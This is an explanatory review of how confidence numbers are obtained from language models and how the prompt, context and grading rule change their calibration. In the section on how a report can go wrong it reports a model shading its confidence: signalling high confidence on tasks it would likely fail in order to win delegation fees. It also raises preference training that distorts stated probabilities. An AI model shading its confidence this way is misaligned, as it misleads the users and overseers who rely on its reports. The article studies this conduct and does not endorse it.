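# How the elicitation protocol shapes the uncertainty a language model reports

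## What is a model's uncertainty report, and when is it honest?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its uncertainty report is anything it gives with an answer to indicate how likely that answer is to be right. This is usually a number, called the model's confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) defines confidence as an estimate of the probability that the chosen answer is correct. People use such numbers to decide which answers to check, and software uses them to decide when to hand a question to a person. The elicitation protocol is the full procedure for obtaining the number, including the prompt, the scale, the surrounding context, any pooling of repeated answers and any reward. Economists have worked for decades on the closely related problem of getting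 people to report their beliefs truthfully, and some of the payment rules they use now serve as training rewards for models.

Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. The model answers "St. Louis" and, when asked how sure it is, writes "90%". That number is its verbalized confidence. The model assigned a probability of 60% to the words of the answer, which is its token-probability confidence. Asked the same question ten more times, it answers St. Louis seven times, so its sampling-consistency confidence is 70%. The answer is right, but one right answer is compatible with all three numbers, so we need to know what an honest number should match before we can call any of them honest.

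### What the model computes

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate this with the question of who directed the film Fight Club. A random draw weighted by the probabilities might pick "David". The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again, and the next draw might be "Fincher". This repeated drawing is called sampling. The user can make the probabilities more or less even with a setting called temperature. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at the standard temperature of 1, they have about 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.55 and 0.45 at 2. If the model gives the same answer in seven samples out of ten, that share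 therefore depends partly on the user's settings.

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Initial training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output without an example answer to copy, a scoring procedure assigns the output a reward, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make higher-reward outputs more likely. The reward may depend on whether the answer was right, whether a human rater liked it, or how well the stated confidence matched the outcome.

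None of the three numbers in the Olympics example directly measures how likely the model takes St. Louis to be. The 0.6 is the probability of a particular string of tokens. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that a claim with many paraphrases may have a low probability in each of them, so "Saint Louis" could have a further 0.1 that a count by meaning would include. The token probability also depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored identical answers after a bare question and again after the prompt that had originally produced them, and the average rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The "90%" is sampled text, so another draw might have read 80% or 95%.

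### Honesty and belief

Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can put into words everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, says that the model should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Both standards compare the report with the model's internal state. A weather forecaster who thinks there is a 90% chance of rain and says so is honest, even if the forecast is poor.

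It is unclear what a language model's uncertainty report describes. Keeling and Street distinguish a mentalist reading, in which degrees of confidence are real mental states that help cause behavior, from a behaviorist reading, in which they are constructs that an observer derives from an agent's choices. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it in the mentalist sense, and that the evidence for such states in models is inconclusive. A model's own statements about its confidence are weak evidence, because training teaches it to mimic how people talk about being sure.

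We can avoid settling this by using "belief" here to mean the probability that best explains how an agent acts, whether or not the agent reports that probability. Suppose the model can either answer the Olympics question or decline, and it gains one point for a right answer, loses four for a wrong one, and gets no points for declining. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 0.8. If the model chooses by expected score and declines, a belief of 0.9 doesn't explain its choice, even if it reported 0.9.

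The definition is useful only if a single probability accounts for a model's choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, fitted one hidden number per case to a model's responses to 16 prompts about that case. For the most capable models, this number predicted responses not used in the fit, and one plainly stated probability recovered over 90% of its predictive performance. Weaker models were much less coherent. However, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that their tests of this kind would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

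### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Most research compares reports with outcomes instead, since right and wrong answers are easier to observe than beliefs. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. Of the answers a model marks 90%, nine in ten should be correct. Suppose a model marks five answers 90% and gets four right, and marks another five 60% and gets two right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, below its stated confidence in both.

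Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual version, which uses bins of equal width and a weighted sum of the gaps. In the example, the gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each bin holds half of the answers, so each gap has a weight of one half and the ECE is 0.15.

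AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. A right answer given at 90% scores 0.01, and a wrong answer given at 90% scores 0.81. The average over the ten answers is 0.225.

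If the model had written 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%, the ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. The AUROC would stay at 0.71, because it depends only on the order of the numbers.

### Four ways a report can go wrong

A report can be honest but wrong if the belief behind it is inaccurate. Yamin and colleagues observe that a decision maker can hold a miscalibrated belief in good faith. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), a small study of two models on 100 trivia questions, shows signs of this. One model made nine errors, and in four of them three further samples all agreed with the original wrong answer. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors.

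A report may also be noisy, varying around the belief for reasons unrelated to the question. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked again for confidence in them, using reworded prompts with the same meaning. The reported confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to move 4% to 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

Mistranslation is a systematic error in turning a model's belief into a number or phrase. Some models barely use the confidence scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average verbalized confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same answers, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness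 Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one direction in the models' internal activations carried well-calibrated information about accuracy, while verbalized confidence lay along another, almost unrelated direction (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction).

This is good evidence that models contain information their stated numbers leave out. It is weaker evidence of mistranslation, because information a researcher can extract isn't necessarily a belief the model acts on. Kumaran had models rate their answers and later decide whether to stand by each answer or abstain. In the models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, ratings on a worded scale predicted that decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. For token probabilities, the difference was about 0.02. Under the working definition, some of these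 stated numbers may therefore reflect a belief fairly well, even though the belief is a poor guide to correctness.

Shading means moving a report away from the belief because of the reward the report brings. To isolate it, an experimenter has to know the model's belief, and the simplest way is to supply it. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a model played an agent that collects a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, even if it then fails. The prompt stated the true probability of success, and the model chose between a high and a low confidence signal. It signaled high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. Inaccurate belief cannot explain this, since the model was told the odds. Random noise would have lowered reports about as often as it raised them, and a model is unlikely to mistranslate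 its belief when choosing between only two signals.

### Why calibration cannot tell them apart

Imagine 100 answers that a model has marked 90%, of which 70 are right. Each of the four faults can produce exactly this record.

| Fault | Belief | How the report came to be 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate belief | 0.9 | The model reported its belief |
| Noise | 0.7 | Reports scatter around 0.7, and these are the ones that landed on 0.9 |
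| Mistranslation | 0.7 | The model writes "90%" wherever its belief is 0.7 |
| Shading | 0.7 | A higher number earns more |

The calibration gap is 0.2 in every row, but only the top row describes an honest report. A wider range of confidence levels helps less than one might hope, because noise and overly extreme beliefs both make high reports too high and low reports too low.

Good calibration doesn't prove that a report is honest either. Lin and colleagues warn that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated individual without sharing that individual's beliefs. Their own training method could also make a model's report differ from its belief. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state, for each arithmetic problem, its average accuracy on problems of that type. As they acknowledge, "10 × 10 = 100" might then be labeled low-confidence because most two-digit multiplications are hard for the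 model. A model that learned such labels perfectly would be calibrated across the whole type but would understate its confidence in this easy problem.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a starker example. Half of the cases have a 0.9 chance of a positive outcome and half have a 0.1 chance, but the forecaster always reports 0.5. Half of the outcomes are positive, so calibration is perfect. The expected Brier score is 0.25, which they break into three parts: 0 for miscalibration, 0.16 for the information the constant report omits, and 0.09 for randomness that no forecaster could remove. A forecaster who reported each case's true probability, 0.9 or 0.1, would have an expected score of 0.09.

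An uninformative report can even have a lower calibration error than a truthful one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that, under existing measures, always reporting the average rate never gets a worse calibration error than reporting the truth. For example, if the true chances for two questions are 0.9 and 0.1, truthful reports have an expected ECE of 0.18, while reporting 0.5 for both has an expected ECE of 0.09. The Brier score does not have this flaw because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true belief has a better expected score than any other report.

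Some researchers compare a model's report with a stand-in for its belief instead of with outcomes. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines faithful calibration as the match between the confidence that a model's wording conveys and the model's intrinsic confidence. A score of 0.5 means that the two are unrelated, and 1 means that they agree perfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) measures intrinsic confidence by whether repeated samples contradict the answer, and it reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models. If agreement between samples is a fair proxy for belief, this measure distinguishes a poor belief from a poor report of it, but it cannot show whether the report suffers from noise, mistranslation or shading.

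### Where an incentive can enter

In an economics experiment, the participant's payment depends on the report, and the experimenter assumes that people prefer more money to less. A language model has no money of its own, and Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify any particular assumption about what a model values or to give it a credible incentive within a simulated task. The experimenter therefore cannot assume that a payment has made the model report truthfully, which is a further reason to use a working definition of belief.

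When a user asks a model how confident it is and the model writes "90%", there is often no reward or penalty that depends on the number.

The prompt may instead describe a payoff, as it did in the delegation game. The model receives no fee, but the description is part of the text from which it predicts its reply, so it can change the number the model reports. Arghal and colleagues also ran the game on real mathematics questions without supplying the odds. When asked directly, the model averaged 0.822 in confidence and 0.726 in accuracy. In the game, the gap between the two doubled from 0.096 to 0.192. These results do not show whether the model has any stake in the fee or is playing the part that the prompt assigned to it.

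A reward applied in training, by contrast, changes the model's parameters. It makes the reports that earned more reward more likely, including in later conversations that mention no reward. This can happen without the model having information about the reward or a goal of obtaining it. Yamin and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning on human preferences leads models to state systematically distorted probabilities. A model whose raters preferred confident answers might therefore give a shaded report of "90%" even to a user who offers no reward.

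## How is a confidence number obtained from a language model?

To see where the three numbers in the Olympics example come from (90% stated, 60% token probability, 70% agreement), suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model has four possible replies:

| Reply | Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 3 | 0.6 |
| Saint Louis | 2 | 0.1 |
| Chicago | 1 | 0.2 |
| Paris | 1 | 0.1 |

The first two replies have the same meaning. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the first token determines the rest of the reply, so every later token has a probability of 1.

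### Asking the model for a number

Lin and colleagues introduced verbalized confidence in 2022 with their fine-tuned GPT-3. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) obtained usable numbers from chat models without special training. Their simplest prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. A program then extracts the number from the reply.

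The request for a confidence number can come in the same message as the question or in a second message, after the model has answered. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, also tried putting the second message in a fresh conversation, because people often find it easier to spot other people's mistakes than their own. In another method, they asked for a confidence in each step of a solution and multiplied the results, so five steps at 95% give an overall confidence of 77%. Tian and colleagues had models list up to four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. They borrowed this idea from psychology research showing that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident.

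The usual confidence scale runs from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to report confidence as a whole number on this scale and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

A prompt can ask for a word instead, but then someone has to translate the word into a number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks models for their own translations of eleven such expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Tian and colleagues tried two other methods. One used a survey of 123 people about probability words. The other used the model's accuracy on a set of test questions. If 80% of the answers it labelled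 "likely" were right, "likely" became 0.8, so the researchers set the number and the model only sorted its answers into groups.

The stated number is itself sampled text, and no step in any of these procedures compares it with the probabilities in the table.

### Reading the token probabilities

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case because the model can answer with a letter, which is a single token. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, keep only the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. If the letter for St. Louis has a probability of 0.54 and the four letters together have 0.90, the confidence is 0.60. This number depends on how the option compares with the others. When Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They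 Know*, replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse.

For an open question, the basic measure is the sequence likelihood, the probability of the whole answer. It is the product of the token probabilities, each of which depends on the question and on the tokens before it:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For "St. Louis" this is 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6. Since every extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, long answers tend to have low likelihoods even when the model has little doubt about them. Many researchers therefore use the length-normalized likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

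(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Length normalization gives "St. Louis", which has three tokens, a score of 0.6^(1/3), or about 0.84. "Saint Louis" gets 0.32 and overtakes "Chicago", which stays at 0.20, although the model is twice as likely to write "Chicago". The four scores add up to 1.46, so they can't be the probabilities of four competing replies. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) remark in *Semantic Uncertainty* that length normalization has had empirical success but has little theoretical justification. It remains common. Nikas and colleagues use it for open questions, and Kim and Kang use it as their main token score.

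Both formulas measure how predictable a piece of text is. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which each word follows naturally from the ones before it.

The bigger practical problem is that companies decide which token probabilities their services return, whereas anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of them. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities from its reasoning models, Anthropic has never offered them, and Google switched them off for Gemini 3.x. Some services return probabilities only for text the model has just generated. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports this limit for GPT-4o, which could not score an answer supplied by the researchers. The limit rules out experiments like Kim and Kang's,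 which score one fixed answer after several prompts.

Tian and colleagues worked around the problem by drawing ten answers and counting how often the most common one appeared. They call the result the model's conditional probability, but in practice it is an agreement rate. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on the responses of seven language models to estimate whether a response is correct. Their confidence number comes from this separate model and doesn't use the answering model's probabilities.

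### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure that combines a question about confidence with a token probability. The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability of the "True" option, usually rescaled so that the two options add up to 1:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

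If "A" has a probability of 0.68 and "B" has 0.17, P(True) is 0.68/0.85, or 0.80. This largely removes the paraphrase problem, because the single token "True" covers the answer however the model worded it. P(True) still depends on the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. Adding examples improved it, and on short answers it improved again when the prompt also listed five of the model's own sampled answers, including the one to be judged.

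Researchers now use the name P(True) for several procedures. Tian and colleagues had no token probabilities, so they asked the true-or-false question repeatedly and counted how often the model chose "True". Meyer and colleagues asked the model for a number in a second call, which makes their P(True) a kind of verbalized confidence.

The same 2022 paper introduced P(IK), for "I know", which estimates whether the model can answer a question before it proposes an answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an added output of the model to predict the share that were right. Because this number depends only on the question, it is the same for a good answer as for a bad one. Such a score can still do well in tests. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), a score based only on the difficulty of each question had an AUROC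 of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

### Counting how often answers agree

Sampling-consistency confidence comes from asking the model the same question k times at a temperature above zero and taking the share of samples that match a given answer. Suppose ten samples contain six "St. Louis", one "Saint Louis", two "Chicago" and one "Paris". Comparing exact wording gives "St. Louis" a confidence of 60%, while comparing meanings gives it 70%.

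The formulas differ in which answer they compare the samples with. Xiong and colleagues use the answer the model originally gave, while *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) uses the most common answer. If the user had received "Chicago", the first formula would give 20%. The second would give 70%, which is the confidence in a different answer. Xiong and colleagues also weight each sample by its stated confidence. With two samples for St. Louis at 90% and 80% and one for Chicago at 60%, St. Louis gets 170/230, or 74%, compared with 67% from a plain count.

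Agreement estimates how often the model would give this answer under the chosen settings, and the estimate is rough when the sample is small. If the true rate is 70%, agreement across ten samples will fall below 60% or above 80% about three times in ten. The three samples that Meyer and colleagues drew allow only four possible scores. Researchers also cannot always choose the settings. Meyer and colleagues could not set a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5, so their agreement rates for that model reflect the provider's default.

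To compare meanings, Kuhn and colleagues used a much smaller language model that judges whether one statement implies another. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. When they checked 300 answers by hand, the method was right about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another. Longer answers are harder to cluster correctly. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct descriptions of heating ice, which the method separates because they present the information in a different order. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared such clusters with a human rater's. Agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.89 on three measures, where 1 is a perfect match.

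Once the answers are in clusters, Kuhn and colleagues compute the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over different meanings:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of cluster c, and the sum runs over all clusters. Entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning. In the Olympics example, it is 1.09 over the four wordings and 0.80 over the three meanings. Entropy measures the spread across all the answers rather than confidence in any one of them, so it would still be 0.80 if Chicago had the 0.7 and St. Louis the 0.2.

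Kuhn and colleagues estimated this quantity by averaging −log p(c) over the clusters they found, weighting each equally. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that this would be correct only if the clusters came up in proportion to their probabilities. In our example, equal weights would give 1.42, although the entropy of three outcomes can't exceed 1.10. A later version, which *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) calls discrete semantic entropy, uses each cluster's share of the samples as its probability. This avoids the error and needs no token probabilities. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still draws ten samples per question, and tests a variant that replaces strict clusters with degrees of similarity.

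The methods give quite different numbers for "St. Louis", at very different cost:

| Method | Confidence | Access needed | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.90 | Text | 1 or 2 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.60 | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.84 | Token probabilities | 1 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Agreement in wording | 0.60 | Text | 10, plus 1 for the answer |
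| Agreement in meaning | 0.70 | Text and a tool that compares meanings | 10, plus 1 for the answer |

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This changes what the token probabilities mean, because the answer's tokens now follow a text that may already contain the answer. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

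p(answer | question) = Σ p(chain | question) × p(answer | question, chain)

Suppose seven in ten of a model's chains of thought conclude that the host was St. Louis. The probability of "St. Louis" might be 0.99 after one of those chains and 0.01 after one of the others. The average is still about 0.70, but nearly all of the uncertainty is now about which chain the model writes, so the token probabilities after a single chain don't show it.

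Welch and colleagues found this pattern in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning raised the probability of the final answer whether or not it was right. They then masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning and scored the same answer again. They measured how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. Sequence likelihood scored 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer brought the score back to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens brought it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that the answer's appearance in the reasoning causes much of the drop, at least on the general-knowledge questions tested here. On mathematics questions, random masking itself did a lot of damage, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

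A model can commit to an answer early in its reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer at once. The probability of its answer typically jumped at a single sentence, and in one model the largest jump was 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in one model and 43% to 68% in another. In much of the later text, the model questioned or rechecked the answer, but its probability hardly changed. The researchers kept only chains that raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which guaranteed a rise but not that most of it would occur at one sentence.

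Confidence can also be computed from the token probabilities of the model's reasoning instead of its final answer. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) leaves out the final answer because the answer's tokens mostly repeat a conclusion the model has already reached. DeepConf averages token confidence over stretches of the reasoning chain and discards low-scoring chains, but *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what this filter detects is chain length.

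Verbalized confidence differs because the model can take its own doubts into account when it writes the number. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models solve a problem, reason about their confidence and then choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. In one example, the answer stayed the same throughout the reasoning, but the stated confidence fell when the model considered an alternative and rose when it rejected it. Tian and colleagues (2023) saw no such benefit when they asked older chat models to explain their thinking first. Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to exploring alternatives and backtracking, and calibration dropped significantly when they removed these steps from the reasoning.

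Agreement between sampled answers remains a meaningful measure of confidence as long as each sample includes a new chain of thought. Resampling only the final answer after a fixed chain would produce almost perfect agreement. Sampling ten full chains takes a lot of compute, although they can run in parallel, and it does not reveal a mistake that all ten share.

### What training does to each number

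A trainer can reward a stated number directly because it is part of the model's output. The words used to express confidence don't need to have their usual meanings. In one version of their experiment, Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3 to express five confidence levels with names such as "john" and "sam", whose meanings came entirely from the training examples. This worked very slightly better than words like "low" and "high". A trainer can also reward P(True) directly, because "True" is something the model can write.

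Token probabilities and agreement rates are by-products of how the model chooses its answers, so training that rewards only right answers can change them without adding any knowledge. On questions like the Olympics one, where three candidate answers have chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being right, a model that samples answers in those proportions will be right 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time, compared with 70% if it always gives the most likely answer. The reward therefore pushes the model toward always giving that answer. The ten samples then always agree and the token probability approaches 1, although the answer still has only a 70% chance of being right.

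Kadavath and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on human preferences appeared badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 fixed most of the problem on three tests. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 become about 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11. This works only if training has left some probability on the other answers, and they caution that more intensive training might cause distortions that changing the temperature cannot undo.

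Training can also reward token confidence directly. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy in the model's output, without needing correct answers for comparison. The paper reports that this improves reasoning, but it also found that confidence in the final answer's tokens was only weakly related to accuracy. This kind of reward can increase when the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

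## How much does the number change when only the protocol changes?

The methods give different numbers, and in 2023 and 2024 three groups of researchers reached different conclusions about which is best. Tian and colleagues found that verbalized confidence was better calibrated than the rate at which ten sampled answers agreed. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples worked better than verbalized confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, favored token probabilities, especially for less common questions.

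Ni's group asked four models, including two versions of GPT-3.5, to answer factual questions and add the word "certain" or "uncertain". They also chose a cut-off that turned the token probabilities into the same two categories, and counted how often each judgment matched whether the answer was right. On questions that people had typed into Google, the token judgment matched 66% to 73% of the time across the four models, and the model's own word 45% to 63%. For less common questions, they gave the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for a child. ChatGPT's token judgment matched on 88% of these questions and its word on 68%.

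However, ChatGPT got only 13% of the less common questions right, so labeling every answer "uncertain" would have been right 87% of the time. The researchers also used the correct answers to a fifth of the questions to choose the token cut-off, but didn't adjust the model's words in a similar way. Much of the token score's lead on these questions may therefore come from the cut-off.

The three groups used different models, questions and prompts, so we can't trace their disagreement to a single cause. One difference that is easy to overlook is whether the prompt that produced the token probability or agreement rate also asked for confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve comparisons of this kind, covering fifteen methods, and found that the prompt asked for confidence in six methods but not in the other nine. For four of the fifteen, they had to infer this from the description of the method.

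### The same answer in different contexts

In May 2026, Kim and Kang tested how much that choice matters. They ran five open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on four datasets covering trivia, school science, common misconceptions and exam questions. This gave 20 model-dataset settings, each with 734 to 1,155 questions. Each model gave an answer and a probability in one reply to a prompt from Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and measured the answer's length-normalized likelihood after different texts.

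In the bare context, only the question and the word "Answer:" came before the answer. In the generating context, the answer followed the full confidence prompt and the word "Guess:", as it had when the model produced it.

The average token score rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the generating context. The average was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings in the bare context, and above accuracy in all 20 in the generating context. Which context gives better calibration therefore depends on how often the model is right. If accuracy is 30%, an average score of 0.15 is off by 15 percentage points and one of 0.73 is off by 43. If accuracy is 70%, the errors are 55 and 3 points. In the experiment, the generating context gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

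These gains and losses cancel out in the overall average, where the token score's ECE was 0.309 in one context and 0.308 in the other. The researchers therefore took the gap between the ECE of verbalized confidence and that of the token score in each setting, and measured how far it moved when the context changed. The average size of the gap was 0.304 in the bare context, and it moved by 0.287. For AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and moved by 0.189. The 95% interval for the movement excluded zero in 19 of the 20 settings for ECE and in 17 for AUROC.

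Which score was better changed between the two contexts in 8 of the 20 settings under each measure, counting only settings where the intervals showed a clear winner in both contexts. Without that condition, there were 13 reversals under AUROC.

In the experiment, the token score's AUROC rose with the new context in all 20 settings, from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, while the AUROC of verbalized confidence stayed at 0.702. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shrinking the scale cannot explain the rise. The new context must have moved some right answers up relative to wrong ones.

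Correcting the scale afterwards therefore does not solve the problem. Kim and Kang fitted a separate curve for each context to convert token scores into better-calibrated probabilities. With these curves, the Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the generating context. Using the curve from the other context worsened the score by 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other.

The token score is higher partly because it is read in the same context where the model chose the answer. To check this, the researchers collected a second set of answers with a prompt that asked only for a short guess. In the bare context, the two sets had almost the same average score (a difference of 0.008). After the confidence prompt, the answers produced by that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than the second set. The ranking for the second set was also best after the short-guess prompt,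 with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 after the confidence prompt and 0.573 in the bare context.

### Which part of the prompt matters

The two contexts differ in several ways, so the researchers also made the changes in steps:

| Text before the answer | Average token score | Token AUROC | Verbalized AUROC minus token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, then "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | +0.134 |
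| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | +0.153 |
| Added instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | −0.019 |
| Full confidence prompt, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | −0.055 |

The instruction to give only a short guess made the most difference, although it does not mention confidence. This is probably because chat models often answer a bare question in a full sentence. The reply "St. Louis" alone would then have a low probability even if the model always named that city.

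This makes the choice of baseline important. Switching from the short-guess instruction to the full confidence prompt changed the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, with no clear reversals. Two researchers could both use a prompt without a confidence request and still disagree about which score is better.

Asking for a probability had little effect on the ranking. It lowered the token score's AUROC by 0.002 when the answer followed "Guess:" and by 0.033 when it followed "Answer:". It raised the average score from 0.663 to 0.732 with "Guess:", but only from 0.608 to 0.612 with "Answer:". Because the effect of each edit depends on the others, Kim and Kang do not assign a fixed share of the change to any one part of the prompt.

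In January 2026, Xia and colleagues found token scores much more stable. They tried ten wordings of the instruction to answer, using 11 models and 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. For each question, they kept the wordings that led to answers with the same meaning and took the standard deviation of the confidence scores across those wordings. This standard deviation averaged about 0.05 for sequence likelihood. But all ten wordings asked for a brief answer, so they didn't test the change that mattered most in the other experiment.

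The grading rule can also determine the outcome of a comparison without changing any confidence score. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. Requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39% in the 15 settings where they compared the two rules. In the bare context, the stricter rule shifted the ECE gap by 0.181 in favor of the token score, whose values had mostly been too low. In the generating context, where both kinds of confidence were already too high, the gap changed by only 0.005. Using only the first token's probability changed the gap by 0.054 to 0.060, and other ways of estimating calibration error changed it by at most 0.027.

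Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their program had marked as incorrect. The program had rejected four correct answers from one model and three from the other, in one case because of the difference between "Hazell" and "James Hazell". Marking a confident, correct answer as an error makes the model look overconfident.

Context also affects larger models. In four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, the average change was 0.306 to 0.359 in ECE and 0.202 to 0.295 in AUROC, at least as large as in the main experiment. In base models, which have had only the initial training, the average change was smaller, at 0.140 in ECE and 0.137 in AUROC, and the token score's AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. The base-model results are less reliable because some of these models rarely followed the requested format, and one gave usable replies to only 12% of the questions.

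Context also mattered less when the models chose from lettered options. In four of the five models, the ECE gap moved by 0.057 or less, and there was no clear reversal under AUROC. In the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the gap moved by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

### When the model rates a supplied answer

The main experiment kept the stated confidence fixed. To find out what affects it, Kim and Kang inserted an answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability.

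On trivia questions, models gave a correct answer 0.114 more confidence when it was worded in the dataset's main form than in another accepted form. The main form also matched the wording of the models' own correct answers more often, 77% of the time compared with 18% for the other form.

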